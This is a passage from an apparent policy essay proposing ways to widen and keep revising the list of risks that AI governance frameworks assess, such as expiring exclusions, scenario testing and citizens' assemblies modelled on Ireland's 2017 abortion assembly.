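Fixed review dates would force someone to revisit the document. For example, version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework appeared in September 2026, a year after version 2.0, and added a part dedicated to the risks of AI agents. Regular revision may not have caused the addition, since the break-ins had made headlines that summer. But a right to reconsider may achieve nothing unless the reviewer has to reach a decision. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha give the example of the US National Institutes of Health, which can step in when the owner of a patent on publicly funded research fails to make a treatment accessible, but had never used this power by 2015. One solution would be for each exclusion to expire on a set date unless the company renews it and explains why.

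Authors can also test a scope against several scenarios. A risk that matters in only one of them may need just a modest response, but it is hard to justify leaving out a risk that matters in all of them. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a similar case for pragmatic regulation that isn't tied to a single predicted future. The healthcare experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives this approach some support, although it measured ideas rather than rules. The result also depends on who writes the scenarios, since two forecasts by AI specialists would probably produce a shorter list of harms than a set that included one by nurses or warehouse workers.

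Public deliberation goes furthest, because it lets people outside the field add a risk. Past attempts mostly stopped short of giving the public control over the list of risks, including the appointment of public representatives to the National Institutes of Health committee after Asilomar and James Watson's decision, as first director of the Human Genome Project, to set aside money for research on the project's ethical and social effects. Watson did this partly so that nobody could accuse him of being "a closet eugenicist".

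Better evidence comes from outside technology, in Ireland. In 2017 a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people and a chair recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, an issue that politicians had avoided for years, and voters approved the change in 2018. The assembly could only advise, and parliament still had to call the referendum. A similar assembly for AI could have the power to add a risk to the list for assessment, while specialists decided how to test for it and legislators decided how to respond. A badly chosen addition would then waste only one assessment. No government has yet shown that this works for AI, so the first assembly should have a plan to track which risks it added and whether anyone acted on them.
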